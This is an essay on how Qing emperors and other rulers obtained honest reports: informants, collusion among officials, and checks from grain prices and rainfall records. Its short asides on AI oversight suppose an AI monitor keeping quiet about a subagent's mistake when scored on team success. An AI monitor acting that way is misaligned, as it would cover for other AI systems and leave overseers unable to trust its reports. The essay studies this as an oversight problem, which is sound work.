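An extra informant is not always worth having. Suppose a flood has destroyed 40 percent of a county's harvest, and the court would like to waive 40 percent of its taxes. The magistrate wants 50 percent waived, and the provincial treasurer, who has to cover the lost revenue, wants 30. Both know the true loss. The court announces that it will follow the magistrate's reported figure unless the treasurer then objects, in which case it will subtract 20 percentage points from that figure.

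If the magistrate honestly reports 40, an objection would reduce the waiver to 20, which is as far from the 30 the treasurer wants as 40 is, so the treasurer has no reason to object. If the magistrate claims 50, the treasurer objects and the waiver falls to 30, so the magistrate would have done better to tell the truth. But the magistrate can claim 70. The treasurer objects, the court takes off 20 points, and the magistrate gets the 50 he wanted.

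A cleverer rule would not solve the problem completely. Krishna and Morgan (2001) prove in *A model of expertise* that two biased experts who speak in turn, once each, never reveal everything they know. They also show that hearing both rather than just one is always worthwhile if their biases are in opposite directions, and never worthwhile if they are in the same direction. A prefect who wants as much tax relief as the magistrate does will endorse the magistrate's inflated figure. Experts with opposite biases may reveal everything in a longer debate, where they can rebut each other.

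An emperor could hold a debate of this kind by post. He could write a treasurer's objection into the margin of the magistrate's next memorial, without naming its source, and wait for the answer. But this used up his limited attention, and each round with the far provinces took weeks.

In the model, the second expert hears what the first has said, whereas officials who sent sealed palace memorials wrote without seeing each other's. Keeping reports separate can make even like-minded informants useful. Suppose the magistrate and the prefect each want the court to waive ten points too much, and the court waives the lower of the two figures they report. If each expects the other to be honest, neither gains by exaggerating, because the court will use the honest figure. But if they meet beforehand and both add ten points, both get what they want.

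Emperors therefore had good reason to take reports from people with different careers. A bondservant who ran a textile factory owed his position to the imperial household, while the governor of the same province depended on the regular bureaucracy. The two might still become friends, and then the emperor could not easily tell whether their reports agreed because both were accurate or because the men had coordinated them.

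Informants who don't collude can also make things up. The World of Chinese tells how Wei Xuantong, a minister under the Tang ruler Empress Wu, faced execution after a rival falsely accused him of disloyalty. A colleague advised him to invent a report about someone else, because informers could get an audience, where he could plead his own case. Wei refused, but others in his position presumably did not. If informing is the surest way to reach the ruler, people with nothing to report have a motive to invent something.

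### The Grand Council

The Yongzheng Emperor answered memorials himself on a scale that no later ruler matched. Nearly a hundred scholars took part in a Kyoto research group that met from 1949 to 1971 to study his published replies. Wu Yue's history of the group, *宮崎市定與雍正硃批諭旨研究班* (2025), concludes that Yongzheng's reforms did not last because one man's energy was limited, and so were the institutions he worked with.

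He had some help from small groups he set up in the inner court in the 1720s to handle the money and planning for his wars. These developed into the Grand Council, which by the 1730s was the government's most important decision-making body.

The first task of the Council's staff was to copy memorials. Each original had to go back to its author, so without a copy the court would have no record of what it had decided until the end of the year. From 1730 the Council's clerks copied nearly everything that passed through their office, along with the enclosures, the emperor's replies and their dates. This meant that the clerks also read the secret memorials they copied.

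Bartlett's *Monarchs and Ministers* (1991) describes how the councillors came to read the memorials, summarize them and propose replies for the emperor to approve. They understood that whoever managed the flow of information would have a large say in decisions. Under the Qianlong Emperor (reigned 1736 to 1795), the palace memorial thus acquired much of the apparatus it had been designed to avoid, including a new version of the Ming practice of drafting replies.

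More memorials meant more work for this staff. The Beijing and Taipei archives hold about 727,000 palace memorials, and only 6 percent date from the Kangxi and Yongzheng reigns. The rest come to between ten and eleven a day from 1735 to the end of the dynasty, compared with seven a day under Yongzheng. If the surviving memorials are roughly representative, the average load rose by only about half. The Council's growth was therefore probably due in part to wars, which brought sudden surges of paperwork, and to emperors who were less willing to handle everything themselves.

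Because the private channel worked, officials would naturally prefer writing directly to the emperor over going through an office full of clerks. According to Harvard University, they increasingly used palace memorials for fairly minor questions. Each official gained by doing so, but together they sent so many memorials that the court had to employ people to sort them. A person who lets dozens of AI subagents report to him directly could likewise receive too many reports to sort alone.

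The councillors' position was still weaker than that of the Ming eunuchs. In principle the emperor opened each memorial before the Council saw it, so the councillors could influence his reply but could not easily hide the memorial from him. Heshen, a grand councillor and the Qianlong Emperor's favourite, got around this by having officials send the Council a duplicate of each memorial, so he knew its contents as soon as the emperor did. Liu Jin had done much the same under the Ming. The Jiaqing Emperor banned the duplicates in 1799 and also told ministers in the capital not to let the councillors know in advance what they would write.

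A memorial from 1860 shows how far the form had moved from its origins. British and French troops had occupied Beijing, and the Xianfeng Emperor had fled north to Jehol. His brother, Prince Gong, and two other officials wrote jointly to report that the British had rejected a proposed edict and submitted their own version. They quoted what two further officials had told them and sent the memorial by the public military post at the fastest official rate of 600 li, roughly 300 kilometres, a day. The emperor still replied in substance, asking in red ink whether the British wanted the text only as proof of the agreement or meant to circulate it to the provinces. If it was only for proof, he saw no harm in accepting it.

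### Who was in charge?

Bartlett found that the Grand Council's control of the document traffic tended to reduce the emperor's independence and, in the end, his power. But she did not think the government suffered for it. In *Communications to the Editor*, an exchange of letters with the historian Norman Kutcher, she wrote that the more she studied the eighteenth-century Qing government, the more she admired it as "responsible and reasonable". Emperors could refuse what their ministers wanted, but they needed the ministers' cooperation to carry out most of their own plans. The Qianlong Emperor approved nearly all of his ministers' recommendations on major policy, sometimes amended one, and rarely rejected any outright.

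Other historians think the emperor kept control. *The Grand Council of the Ch'ing dynasty* (1985) calls the Council an efficient and autocratic institution that worked under the emperor's direct supervision and enlarged his power. On this view, he had more capable assistants and could do far more with them than alone.

Lin Hu (2022), in *军机处与清代皇权*, objects to Bartlett's method, arguing that historians can't measure imperial power from the procedure for handling documents and need to find out how people actually reached the decisions. Suppose an emperor approves 98 of every 100 drafts without a change. The councillors may be running the government while he signs. Or they may have worked out what he wants, perhaps because he told them that morning, and written it down for him. The archive would look the same in either case, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of whether the emperor had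 kept control.

Rare confrontations between the emperor and his officials are more informative. After his wife died in 1748, the Qianlong Emperor turned on his officials in a scandal over their conduct, and in 1768 he drove the hunt for sorcerers. Bartlett accepts that the emperor could intervene like this whenever he chose, but points out that each campaign lasted less than a year, while the rest of the government's work never stopped. Both campaigns show that he could still force his officials to act, though the sorcery case also shows that he could not make them tell him the truth.

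The emperor seems to have kept the power to overrule any decision he paid attention to, but he increasingly relied on the councillors to prepare decisions and remember earlier ones. This probably worked well when the councillors were honest and the emperor was alert, but it worked badly in the Qianlong Emperor's old age, when he trusted Heshen.

### The end of the routine memorial

Routine memorials continued alongside the private palace memorials for nearly two centuries. Liu Zhengyun's *具题与折奏之间* (2017) shows that officials gradually moved business from one to the other by asking permission to report particular matters in palace memorials. The system is usually described as using routine memorials for ordinary affairs and palace memorials for important ones, which fits the result of these requests better than the original design. After the Qianlong reign, the palace memorial was an official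 document like the routine memorial it was replacing, and no longer a private letter.

In September 1901 the court ordered officials to use palace memorials for everything they still sent as routine memorials, saying it wanted to get rid of empty paperwork. Liu regards this as the last step in the change. From then on, officials sent even their most ordinary business by the route that the Kangxi Emperor had once told two bondservants to keep secret.

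## When informed officials stay silent together

A sealed memorial could carry bad news past every office between a province and the throne, but only if someone in the province wrote it. In 1703, floods and drought caused widespread famine in Shandong, and all the officials there hid it. The Kangxi Emperor found out only because he passed through on a tour of the south.

Such a cover-up works only if everyone who knows enough and can reach the emperor keeps quiet. In a Qing province, that was a small group. Miao and colleagues find that three officials sent more than 80 percent of the memorials about disasters: the governor-general (who often oversaw several provinces), the governor, and the administration commissioner (or treasurer). Junior officials who were allowed to write to the emperor mostly sent thanks and good wishes.

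The three had reasons to hide even a flood that was nobody's fault. Promotion depended heavily on the emperor's impression of a man, and bad news could spoil it. A flood also raised the question of what had happened to the money for the dykes.

### Why a supervisor covers for the people he supervises

The economist Tirole modeled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published in a journal in 1986). In the model, a supervisor stands between the principal and the agent and sees more of the agent's work than the principal can. If the supervisor is honest, the principal's task is easy. He pays the supervisor a fixed salary, so the supervisor has no reason to lie, and pays the agent according to the supervisor's reports.

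Suppose a court pays a contractor 500 ounces of silver for a sound dyke and 400 for a rotten one, and relies on an inspector to say which it is. A bad report costs the contractor 100 ounces, so he will pay the inspector up to 100 for a good one. The inspector's salary is the same either way, so even a small bribe makes lying worthwhile.

The court could outbid the contractor by paying the inspector more than 100 ounces for each rotten dyke he reports, but he might then report rot in sound dykes. Or it could cut the contractor's penalty to 20 ounces, which leaves the two men little to gain from colluding but also gives the contractor less reason to build well. Tirole expects organisations to lean towards weak incentives, like this smaller penalty, and towards fixed rules that leave supervisors little discretion.

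In the worst case, the supervisor can understate faults freely and the principal has no other evidence. The principal then learns nothing, however much he pays, and does better not to hire a supervisor. He is better off if the evidence is "hard", meaning that a supervisor can hide it but not forge it. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that collusion costs the principal nothing extra when the supervisor monitors the agent's effort and reports hard evidence. An inspector who must produce the rotten timber can't easily invent a fault, so it is safer to pay him for finding one.

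Tirole doubts that bribes are common, since they leave evidence. When a foreman covers for his workers, they repay him by not making trouble in his workshop, and defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with. Each side has to trust the other to return such favours later, so they are easier to arrange between people who expect to keep working together. An AI monitor might keep quiet about a subagent's mistake without being offered a favour. It would already have a reason to if its developers scored it on whether the whole team finished the task.

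A murder case from the Yongzheng reign shows how supervisors and the officials they supervise can end up on the same side without a bribe. Tu Rusong, a villager in Macheng, Hubei, was accused of killing his missing wife. The case lasted six years, more than twenty officials took part in the hearings, and the verdict changed several times. The court had approved Tu's execution by the time his wife turned up alive.

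Every capital case went through several levels of review, which should have caught the mistake. Shi Zhiqiang 史志强 (2021) explains in *冤案何以产生* that lower officials sounded out their superiors before they ruled, so the reviewers were checking a judgment they had helped to shape. Because the law also held judges responsible for errors, lower officials had a reason to defend their errors, and higher officials had a reason to keep sending the case back instead of trying it themselves.

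### What colleagues could do to an informant

The three senior officials of a province were closer to equals, and they stayed silent together partly out of fear. Miao and colleagues describe how Su Tingkui, who was in charge of the Yellow River works, and the governor of Henan asked for a million ounces of silver to mend a broken dyke. When 300,000 were left over, Su returned them to the state instead of sharing them with the governor, and soon lost his post on a false charge. Junior men ran greater risks. Local officials murdered Li Yuchang, a candidate for a magistrate's post, when he was about to report their embezzlement in Shanyang.

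Colleagues can punish an official who reports for as long as they serve together, so the time they have left matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official who reports a hidden flood gains 3 in imperial favour, and his colleagues then make his life worse by 1 in each remaining year together. He cares less about later trouble, so he counts the first year's as 0.9, the second's as 0.81, and so on. With three shared years left, the retaliation adds up to 2.44, so he still gains by reporting. With four, it adds up to 3.10, and he does better to keep quiet.

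The emperor could persuade an official to report by raising the reward. A reward of 3.7 would be enough with five years left, and anything above 9 would be enough however long the men had to serve together. He could also hide the informant's name. If the colleagues had only an even chance of finding out who wrote, the informant's expected loss would halve, and he would gain by reporting even with ten years left.

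### A model of shared silence

Miao and colleagues use a fuller model, in which an informant also loses the benefit of future cover-ups. Two officials share a province for two periods, then move on to new partners and never meet again. When a disaster strikes, both know about it, and each decides separately whether to tell the court, which may also find out for itself.

Say that each official gets 10 if both stay silent and the court never learns of the disaster, and nothing if it does. If both report, each gets 5, because the emperor thinks less of people who bring bad news. If only one reports, he gets 7 and his partner gets nothing. (These numbers are for illustration, but they keep the proportions of an example in the paper.)

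If two officials face this choice only once, and one expects the other to keep quiet, his own silence is worth 10 multiplied by the chance that the court doesn't find out. That is more than the 7 he would get by reporting alone, as long as the court's chance of finding out is below 30 percent. Between 30 and 50 percent, both would be better off if both kept quiet, but each would do better by reporting alone, so an agreement to keep quiet wouldn't hold. Above 50 percent, both are better off reporting.

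The prospect of further disasters makes silence easier to sustain. An official who informs in the first period can't expect his partner to cover for him in the second, and if his name leaks, later partners won't cover for him either. In the paper's example, disasters strike in 60 percent of periods, an official has an 80 percent chance of continuing to another posting, and an informant's name leaks 15 percent of the time. Silence can now be sustained as long as the chance of discovery is no higher than 46 percent in the first period and 39 percent in the second.

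The model assumes that every chance of discovery from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Officials then successfully hide about 35 percent of disasters in the first period and 31 percent in the second, compared with 26 percent if they faced the choice only once. In the model, colleagues retaliate against an informant only by no longer covering for him, though men like Su's governor could do much worse.

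In the model, officials conceal more when they have longer left to serve together, when disasters are frequent and when informants' names leak easily. They conceal less when the reward for being the only one to report is larger.

### Memorials against chronicles

To test these predictions, Miao and colleagues collected palace memorials about disasters from 1723 to 1909. The paper gives their number as 8,035 in one place and 7,714 in another. The researchers matched the memorials with disasters recorded in a draft history of the dynasty and in local chronicles, which respected scholars compiled county by county without central censorship. These sources record a disaster in 6,898 county-years (one county in one year). For 3,775 of these, or 54.7 percent, the researchers found no matching memorial, so officials reported fewer than half.

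I would not lean heavily on that percentage.

The records cover 1,535 counties over 187 years and contain an average of one disaster per county every 42 years, which seems far too few for a country with so many floods and droughts. The chroniclers probably left out many smaller events, which officials may have been even less likely to report. But the chroniclers also wrote some entries long afterwards, and a flood entered under the wrong year would look like a concealed one. The study also counts only palace memorials, so it would miss a disaster that an official reported in a routine memorial.

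Such errors matter less for the main finding, because a chronicler's mistakes shouldn't depend on when the officials were due for evaluation. The three senior officials were evaluated every three years, after which the court might move them. Miao and colleagues use the time until the next evaluation to approximate how long the three expected to serve together. Each additional year is associated with an increase of 2.5 percentage points in the chance of concealment, for example from 54.7 to 57.2 percent. The abstract gives the increase as 2.5 percent, which would be only a little over half as large.

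The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.3 points, so the real effect could plausibly be anything from about zero to five points. The draft also multiplies the estimate by 6.4, the average number of affected counties, and describes the result as a 16 percent rise per province. But the product is 0.16 of a county, or one extra hidden disaster per province about every six years.

The figure barely changes when the researchers exclude demoted officials, or dates near imperial birthdays and accessions, when everybody wrote to the emperor anyway. It jumps to 19 points when they control for the number of local disasters, and that increase is hard to explain.

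Another difficulty is that the evaluations followed a national timetable. The study compares counties within the same year, so much of the variation it uses seems to come from provinces where an evaluation ran late. Evaluations were sometimes delayed because a new governor did not yet know his province, and he might have reported fewer disasters because he had heard of fewer. Miao and colleagues test for ignorance by checking whether officials hid more disasters in counties far from the provincial capital. Officials did not, but a new governor could be ignorant of nearby counties too.

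The economist Randall Morck, who discussed the paper at a conference in Singapore in 2025, found the main result credible but questioned some of the statistics. One flood can hit many neighbouring counties, so the 6,898 county-years are not all independent cases. Rebels also cut some officials off from the court, so even loyal officials would have sent no reports. Concealment does look much worse after 1850, during the Taiping and Nian rebellions.

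Several other circumstances went with much larger differences in concealment:

| Circumstance | Change in concealment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Province at the end of the imperial road network | +27.9 |
| A trusted confidant of the emperor in a senior local post | +27.3 |
| Only two senior officials in the province | +12.0 |
| Heshen's years of dominance at court | +10.1 |
| A senior official's last five years before death or illness | −8.7 |
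| Anti-corruption campaigns | −9.0 |
| Disaster affecting more than one province | −18.4 |
| More censors inspecting the region | −20.2 |

Most of these results fit the model. A traveller was less likely to pass through a province at the end of the road, and neighbours could report a flood that crossed the border. A dying man had few years left to suffer retaliation. But emperors did not place confidants or censors at random. Heshen's dominance and the campaigns also affected the whole country at once, so anything else unusual about those years could explain the results. Some smaller results are weaker still. Ties between local officials and a grand councillor were associated with 1.8 points more concealment, but Miao and colleagues no longer mark this as statistically significant in their 2025 slides.

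Some of the silence may have been harmless. Officials were 4.8 percentage points more likely to leave out a disaster that affected only one county, perhaps because they could cope without help. But the other patterns looked similar for small and large disasters, so a wish not to bother the emperor can't easily explain them.

Famine was also 2.9 percentage points more likely where officials had hidden a disaster, and rebellion 0.6 points more likely. (The study's text gives 6 percent for rebellion, but its table gives 0.006.) Late relief is a natural explanation, since the court could not send grain to a county it thought was doing well. Rebellion could also have come first and stopped the reports, and the study does not measure how severe each disaster was. We therefore can't use these figures to estimate how many famines or revolts an honest report would have prevented.

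### The droughts that never happened

Officials in the model never invent a disaster, but officials in Gansu, a poor, dry province in the north-west, invented droughts for years. From 1774 the court allowed the province to sell the title of Imperial Academy student for grain, to fill the granaries against famine. Wang Danwang, the treasurer, took silver instead. The accounts listed grain that the granaries didn't hold, so he and his colleagues reported droughts and wrote off the missing grain as relief for the hungry.

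The fraud required many officials to cooperate. Magistrates certified the false droughts, their superiors passed the reports on, and officials throughout the province took a share. Provinces usually had three officials who could expose one another, but Gansu had had no separate governor since 1764, which left only Governor-general Le'erjin and the treasurer. Miao and colleagues find that provinces with just these two posts hid real disasters 18.3 percentage points more often.

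The Qianlong Emperor was suspicious early on and asked why so many people in such a poor province were buying titles, but Le'erjin had an answer ready. In 1777 a minister inspected the granaries and reported that they were in order. Wang became governor of Zhejiang that year, and his successor as treasurer, Wang Tingzan, continued the scheme.

Reports of rain exposed the scheme in 1781. A Muslim revolt brought in commanders from outside the province, among them the grand councillors Agui and Heshen, and their dispatches mentioned heavy rain. The emperor wondered why it was suddenly so wet in a province where officials reported drought every year, and told Agui to investigate. The commanders had been writing about a war and had no reason to make their remarks on the rain fit the treasurer's accounts.

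The court beheaded Wang Danwang, had Wang Tingzan strangled and ordered Le'erjin to kill himself. The usual count is 56 executions and 46 banishments, though Miao and colleagues write that the court sentenced everyone involved to death. Even then, Chen Huizu, the governor-general responsible for confiscating Wang Danwang's property in Zhejiang, stole some of the gold by swapping it for silver. He too eventually had to kill himself.

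In *乾隆朝官員貪腐原因新探*, a study of the fraud, Li Chong 李翀 blames an emperor who wanted unlimited personal control but had limited means of exercising it. Officials obeyed him outwardly and did as they liked. The case also exposes a gap in the statistics on concealment. Miao and colleagues find that counties with tax difficulties did not report more disasters, and conclude that relief money was not officials' main motive. But their sample contains only disasters recorded in the chronicles or the draft history, so an invented drought would not appear in it.

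### Protecting and rewarding the informant

Secrecy can ease the fear of retaliation, but it works badly in a small group. If the emperor reprimands a governor-general for hiding a flood that only two other men could have reported, the governor-general can guess who informed on him even if the report stays secret. The emperor could protect the informant by waiting until a traveller or someone in a neighbouring province had also mentioned the flood, but the victims would then wait longer for grain.

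Rewards can also be too large. In the model, if reporting alone leaves an official better off than a quiet year with no disaster, officials start reporting disasters that haven't happened whenever the court is unlikely to check. Punishing honest bad news less is safer, because it narrows the gap between reporting and successful silence without making accusation worthwhile. Officials did hide slightly more disasters of the kinds the researchers class as preventable, such as fires and epidemics, for which the emperor was more likely to blame them. But never blaming anyone for a flood would also have let off the men who stole the dyke money.

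An informant also needs the emperor to believe him. In 1786 the Qianlong Emperor sent a team under the revenue minister Cao Wenzhi to investigate missing grain in Zhejiang, and asked Dou Guangnai, the province's education commissioner, to do the same. According to Miao Xinhao 繆心毫 (2004), in *乾隆朝黃梅案中民意的塑造及其影響*, the emperor hoped they would watch each other. Instead the other investigators contradicted Dou, and the emperor dismissed him. Dou recovered his standing only by doing what few officials would have done, collecting receipts that proved a county magistrate had extorted money from residents.

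Emperors also watched for signs that officials had agreed on a story. The Jiaqing Emperor noticed that two colleagues in Hubei had used the same phrase about comforting His Majesty, and he scolded both for comparing notes. The rebuke probably taught other officials to vary their wording.

### Moving officials around

The rule of avoidance, which banned officials from serving in their home provinces, did not stop them from forming ties after they arrived. Local loyalty could also help the court. Miao and colleagues find less concealment in places that had produced more holders of the highest examination degree, and suggest that these men, while serving elsewhere, reported disasters in their home areas. If so, the ban had the useful side effect of putting people who cared about a county in posts where its officials could not easily punish them.

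Rotation gives colleagues less time to return favours or take revenge. Tirole recommends it for this reason, citing France's *grands corps*, bodies of senior civil servants who move between organisations and have secure jobs and pay. Qing emperors also tried not to reunite officials who had worked together. In the retaliation example, three-year postings would be short enough to make every official report.

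The Qing evidence suggests a more modest benefit. If the estimate of 2.5 points a year is right, bringing the next evaluation two years closer would reduce concealment by about five points, a quarter of the difference associated with more active censors. The fraud in Gansu continued for four years after Wang Danwang's transfer. A newcomer who takes his share in the first few months has as much to hide as the man he replaced. Replacing all the senior officials at once would make the arrangement harder to pass on, but would leave nobody at the top who knew the province.

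That loss of knowledge is the main drawback of rotation. If an official needs a year to learn how a province works, that year takes up a third of a three-year posting but only a sixth of a six-year one. Until he has built ties with his prefects and magistrates, he may not hear about a flood, in which case he can't report it even if he is willing to. His clerks never rotate, so they can exchange favours with one another for decades.

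## Checking reports against outside evidence

Even a court that rotates its officials often must rely on someone's report that a river has flooded. But a flood also soaks the ground and raises grain prices, and these effects spread beyond one county. A magistrate who wants to hide a flood must therefore also falsify his rain and price figures, and make them agree with figures from places where he has no influence.

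Chinese governments asked for figures on damaged land very early. Wan, Sun and Zhang (2023), in *清代旱涝灾害奏报刍议*, quote a Qin law that told counties to report how much land drought, storms, floods or insects had damaged. Nearby counties sent the report by fast runner and distant ones by post, and it was due by the end of the eighth month. An area was easier to check than a phrase like "poor harvest" because someone else could measure the land again.

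Someone also had to read the figures. Gu Yanwu, the scholar who defended one-year terms for inspectors, records that the Ming founder made local officials report rainfall every month. By 1424 these reports were piling up in the Office of Transmission, which proposed passing them to the supervising secretaries for storage. The new emperor replied that the ruler would then never learn about the rain, and ordered the office to send the reports straight to him.

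### What a price list could reveal

From 1736, every Qing governor had to send the emperor a monthly list of grain prices. County magistrates reported market prices to their prefecture every ten days, and the prefecture reported to the province (Rawski and Li 1992, *Chinese History in Economic Perspective*). The governor's list gave the highest and lowest price of each main grain in each prefecture. In Zhili, the province around Beijing, a full list from the 1780s covered five grains in 17 prefectures, for a total of 170 prices.

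Trade limits how far a magistrate can misreport the price of rice without arousing suspicion. Suppose it costs 0.2 taels (ounces of silver) to carry one shi of rice, about 185 pounds, to the next county. If the two counties' prices differ by more than that, merchants can profit by moving rice until the gap shrinks to 0.2 taels. When the next county reports 1.8 taels, a magistrate can claim anything from 1.6 to 2.0 without seeming suspicious. If transport costs 0.6 taels, he can claim anything from 1.2 to 2.4, which is enough to hide a serious shortage. The check is weakest in remote places, and Miao and colleagues found that officials at the end of the road network also concealed the most disasters.

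Cheap transport can hide a local disaster from the price lists, though. If merchants quickly bring grain into a flooded county, the price there hardly rises, and the list shows little sign of the flood. In a study of Zhili in the same volume, Lillian Li compared actual prices with those she would expect for the year and season. A drought in 1743–44 hit 27 counties, mainly in four prefectures. By July 1744 wheat and millet across the province cost about 13 percent more than expected, but prices in the four prefectures followed the same trend as everywhere else. The lists for the worst months are missing. From the surviving ones, the emperor could have seen that something was wrong in the province, but not where.

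The flood of 1761–63, which affected 53 counties, was much easier to see in grain prices than the earlier drought. Millet rose to just over 40 percent above its expected price and cost more than wheat, normally the luxury grain. During the drought, the government had sent massive relief, which probably held prices down. A steady price could therefore mean that there was no shortage, that relief had worked, or that nobody had updated the figure.

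The list also left out most of what the counties had reported. A prefecture had about six counties on average, and the emperor saw only the highest and lowest of their prices, without the counties' names. If the magistrate with the highest price reported a middling one instead, the second-highest price took its place on the list. Yu Kailiang (2014), in *粮价细册制度与清代粮价研究*, compared surviving district registers with the prefectural lists to find out how officials had condensed the registers. Earlier historians could not check this because they had relied on the central archives alone.

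Missing figures can also distort averages. Academia Sinica warns users of its Qing price database that the provincial averages leave out any prefecture without data. If one prefecture's price is 1.5 taels and another's is 2.5, the average is 2.0, but it drops to 1.5 if the second prefecture sends no report. A clerk who averages only the reports he receives can mistake a missing report for a fall in prices.

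### How reliable the prices were

Most historians who have worked with the price lists trust them, at least for the eighteenth century. Jianan Li, whose thesis uses them to study how well Qing markets worked, gives several reasons. Officials bought grain for the public granaries and their own households, so they needed to know the real price. Emperors questioned odd figures, and other officials who lived in or toured a province sent their own price reports.

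The same granary purchases also gave some officials a reason to lie. An official who bought 10,000 shi at 1.2 taels per shi and recorded a price of 1.4 could pocket 2,000 taels. He had reason to overstate the price, while a magistrate hiding a famine had reason to understate it, so the court could not correct for lying by adjusting every price in one direction. Li adds that senior officials may not have checked the original county reports, and that prefects or provincial treasurers sometimes filled in prices that had not arrived in time.

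The best evidence that the figures had some basis in actual prices comes from Hunan, which exported rice. In Rawski and Li's volume, R. Bin Wong and Peter Perdue found that prices in the exporting prefectures moved together, but not with prices in the other prefectures, as one would expect from other sources on the rice trade. A clerk inventing numbers would probably not have reproduced this pattern by accident.

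Repeated prices are evidence that reports were unreliable. Jianan Li counted how often a prefecture's price differed from the previous month's. For southern rice in January, the share of prefectures with a new price fell from 66 percent in 1740–59 to 47 percent in 1800–20. Winter prices may really have stayed the same, so harvest months are a better test. Northern farmers harvested wheat in early summer, but the share of northern prefectures that repeated June's wheat price in July rose from 7 percent to 33 percent between the same two periods. A third of these markets are unlikely to have stopped reacting to the harvest. Li suggests that the reporting system had become less efficient, and the figures from the second half of the nineteenth century are even worse.

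A long run of identical prices is more suspicious than a single repeat. In 1740–59, southern prefectures reported the same price as the month before in about 22 percent of months. If the months were independent, six repeats in a row would have a chance of 0.22⁶, or about one in 9,000. Months with stable prices tend to cluster, so accurate reports contain such runs more often than that, but a price that stays the same for six months, including a harvest, is still reason to write to the governor. This test catches only lazy officials, because a clerk who changes last month's price by a hundredth of a tael will pass.

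Comparing neighbours' reports is harder to defeat, unless someone has coordinated the figures. In eighteenth-century Zhili, year-to-year changes in wheat prices had a correlation of at least 0.6 in about two thirds of the pairs of prefectures, and the result for millet was similar. Lillian Li notes that trade, shared weather or the government's granaries could each explain this. The governor-general's staff could also have smoothed out awkward differences before sending the list. Prices from just across a provincial border would have been a better check, because they came through a different governor's office.

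### Rain, snow and wet soil

Qing officials also reported the weather. *The rainy season in the Northwestern part of the East Asian Summer Monsoon* (Ge, Hao and colleagues, 2011) describes records of the start, end and duration of each rainfall, how deep the water sank into the soil, and how much snow had settled. According to *Reconstruction of past precipitation in northwestern China by use of historical records* (Nagano and Nakawo), governors-general and governors made these reports on the emperor's orders, and the reports could be used to reconstruct rainfall in more than 80 cities.

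Anyone with a spade could measure the wet soil for a few days after rain. An inspector who arrived a month later could not, but he could still compare the reported dates of rain with a traveller's diary or a report from the next county. A 1797 report from Chengdu, in the south-west, listed six specific days of rain, so one good witness could have contradicted it. An 1858 report says only that two counties had eight rainfalls in a month, which is much harder to disprove.

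The court had a second weather record for a few cities. Academia Sinica describes registers of clear and rainy weather, kept in two-hour units, for Beijing, Nanjing, Suzhou and Hangzhou. The Beijing series runs from 1724 to 1903. The imperial textile factories were in the other three cities, and Li Xu, the bondservant who ran the Suzhou factory, sent the Kangxi Emperor weather registers from there. To hide a false report of drought in Suzhou, a governor would also have had to persuade a servant of the imperial household to change his register.

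Officials in Gansu invented droughts for years, and the province had no such second record to check them against. Its governors reported both the rain and the disasters, so the two kinds of report could agree and both be false.

Ge and colleagues compared the old rain reports with modern instrument readings and worked out rules for identifying the rainy season at three northern sites. They used these rules to estimate when the season began and ended from 1736 to 1900. This suggests that the reports contain real information about the climate. It can't show that a particular governor told the truth about a particular week, because no one was taking instrument readings there at the time.

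### Postmasters and news-writers

Some Islamic empires placed a reporter beside each governor. The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled from Baghdad for most of the period from 762 to 1258, used their official postal service, the *barīd*, for this. Its couriers carried government letters, and its provincial directors, who answered directly to the caliph, sent him news about the governors. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Barīd* notes that a governor who rebelled would try to arrest the postmaster early on. A sudden silence from the postmaster could therefore be a sign of revolt.

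A postmaster's independence also depended on who paid him. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, postal staff drew their salaries from either the central or a provincial treasury. A man paid by the province needed the goodwill of the people he watched. According to Silverstein's *al-Barīd* (2009), by the middle of the ninth century the caliph's resources paid for the entire network, from the stations to the postmaster-general.

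In 822 Tahir, the governor of Khorasan in the east, left the caliph's name out of the Friday sermon, which amounted to a declaration of independence. The postmaster, Kulthum ibn Thabit, reported it to Baghdad even though he expected Tahir to kill him. The chronicler al-Tabari relates that Tahir died suddenly that same day. Tahir's son Talha then gave the postmaster a large gift of money and robes and told him to report the death. Kulthum did so, adding that Talha had taken command of the army. The caliph accepted Talha as governor, and the family held Khorasan for another fifty years.

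The first letter showed the system working well. The second may have been just as accurate, but Kulthum wrote it after accepting a fortune from the man who stood to gain. Although the caliph learned of the defiance promptly, he could not take the province back because he had no easy substitute for Tahir's family and its troops.

The Mughal emperors, who ruled much of India from the sixteenth century, posted news-writers and runners beside provincial officials. Christopher Bayly's *Empire and Information* (1996), a history of intelligence-gathering in north India, describes how they worked. One news-writer reported openly, and the governor could often learn what he had written. Others reported in secret, so a governor who had made a deal with the open news-writer could not be sure that he had silenced every reporter.

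François Bernier, a French physician who lived at the Mughal court in the 1660s, wrote that the news-writers usually colluded with the governors and so did little to restrain their tyranny. Bernier was trying to convince a French minister that Asian despotism ruined countries, so he may have exaggerated. But news-writers did have an incentive to collude. A news-writer lived for years in a town where the governor controlled the soldiers and could make his life pleasant or miserable. As the empire weakened in the eighteenth century, regional rulers took over much of the news network for their own use.

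### The Spanish review and inspection

Besides using reporters who lived beside its officials, the Spanish crown had a judge hold a *residencia*, a public review of an official's conduct, at the end of his term. A crier invited anyone with a grievance to come forward, and the judge also questioned witnesses in private. The official had to stay until the review ended and provide a guarantee that he could pay any fine.

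This timing made it safer to complain, because a departing governor had little time left to retaliate. But his victims might have to wait for justice until his term ended.

The *visita*, an inspection during an official's term, could catch abuses sooner. The inspector could come at any time, and he kept the names of witnesses secret from the officials they testified against. But an inspector bound for Lima had to cross the Atlantic and then the Isthmus of Panama, so officials there could hear he was coming before he arrived.

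Two naval officers, Jorge Juan and Antonio de Ulloa, spent most of the years from 1735 to 1744 in Spanish South America and later wrote a confidential report for the crown. They described district governors in Peru who paid the judges sent to review them, after which the judges discouraged complaints. The two men had quarrelled with the head of the government in Quito, so they were not neutral, but their account identifies the judge as a weak point in the procedure. If 200 people have a grievance and each has only a 2 percent chance of daring to speak, the chance that at least one of them does is 98 percent. A governor would find it very hard to frighten them all, but he doesn't need to if he can bribe the judge.

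### What makes a check hard to corrupt

These systems had four main protections, and officials found a way around each of them.

| Protection | Example | How officials got around it |
|---|---|---|
| A physical measurement that others can repeat | Depth of wet soil | Reporting only the number of rainfalls |
| A separate paymaster | Abbasid postmasters | Giving presents or making threats |
| An open call for complaints | Spanish *residencia* | Bribing the judge |
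| Timing the official can't predict | Spanish *visita* | Getting advance warning |

A measurement is most useful when someone with no stake in the result takes it, or when a machine records it automatically, as in a software log. Grain prices are a mixed case, because the market sets them but an official writes them down.

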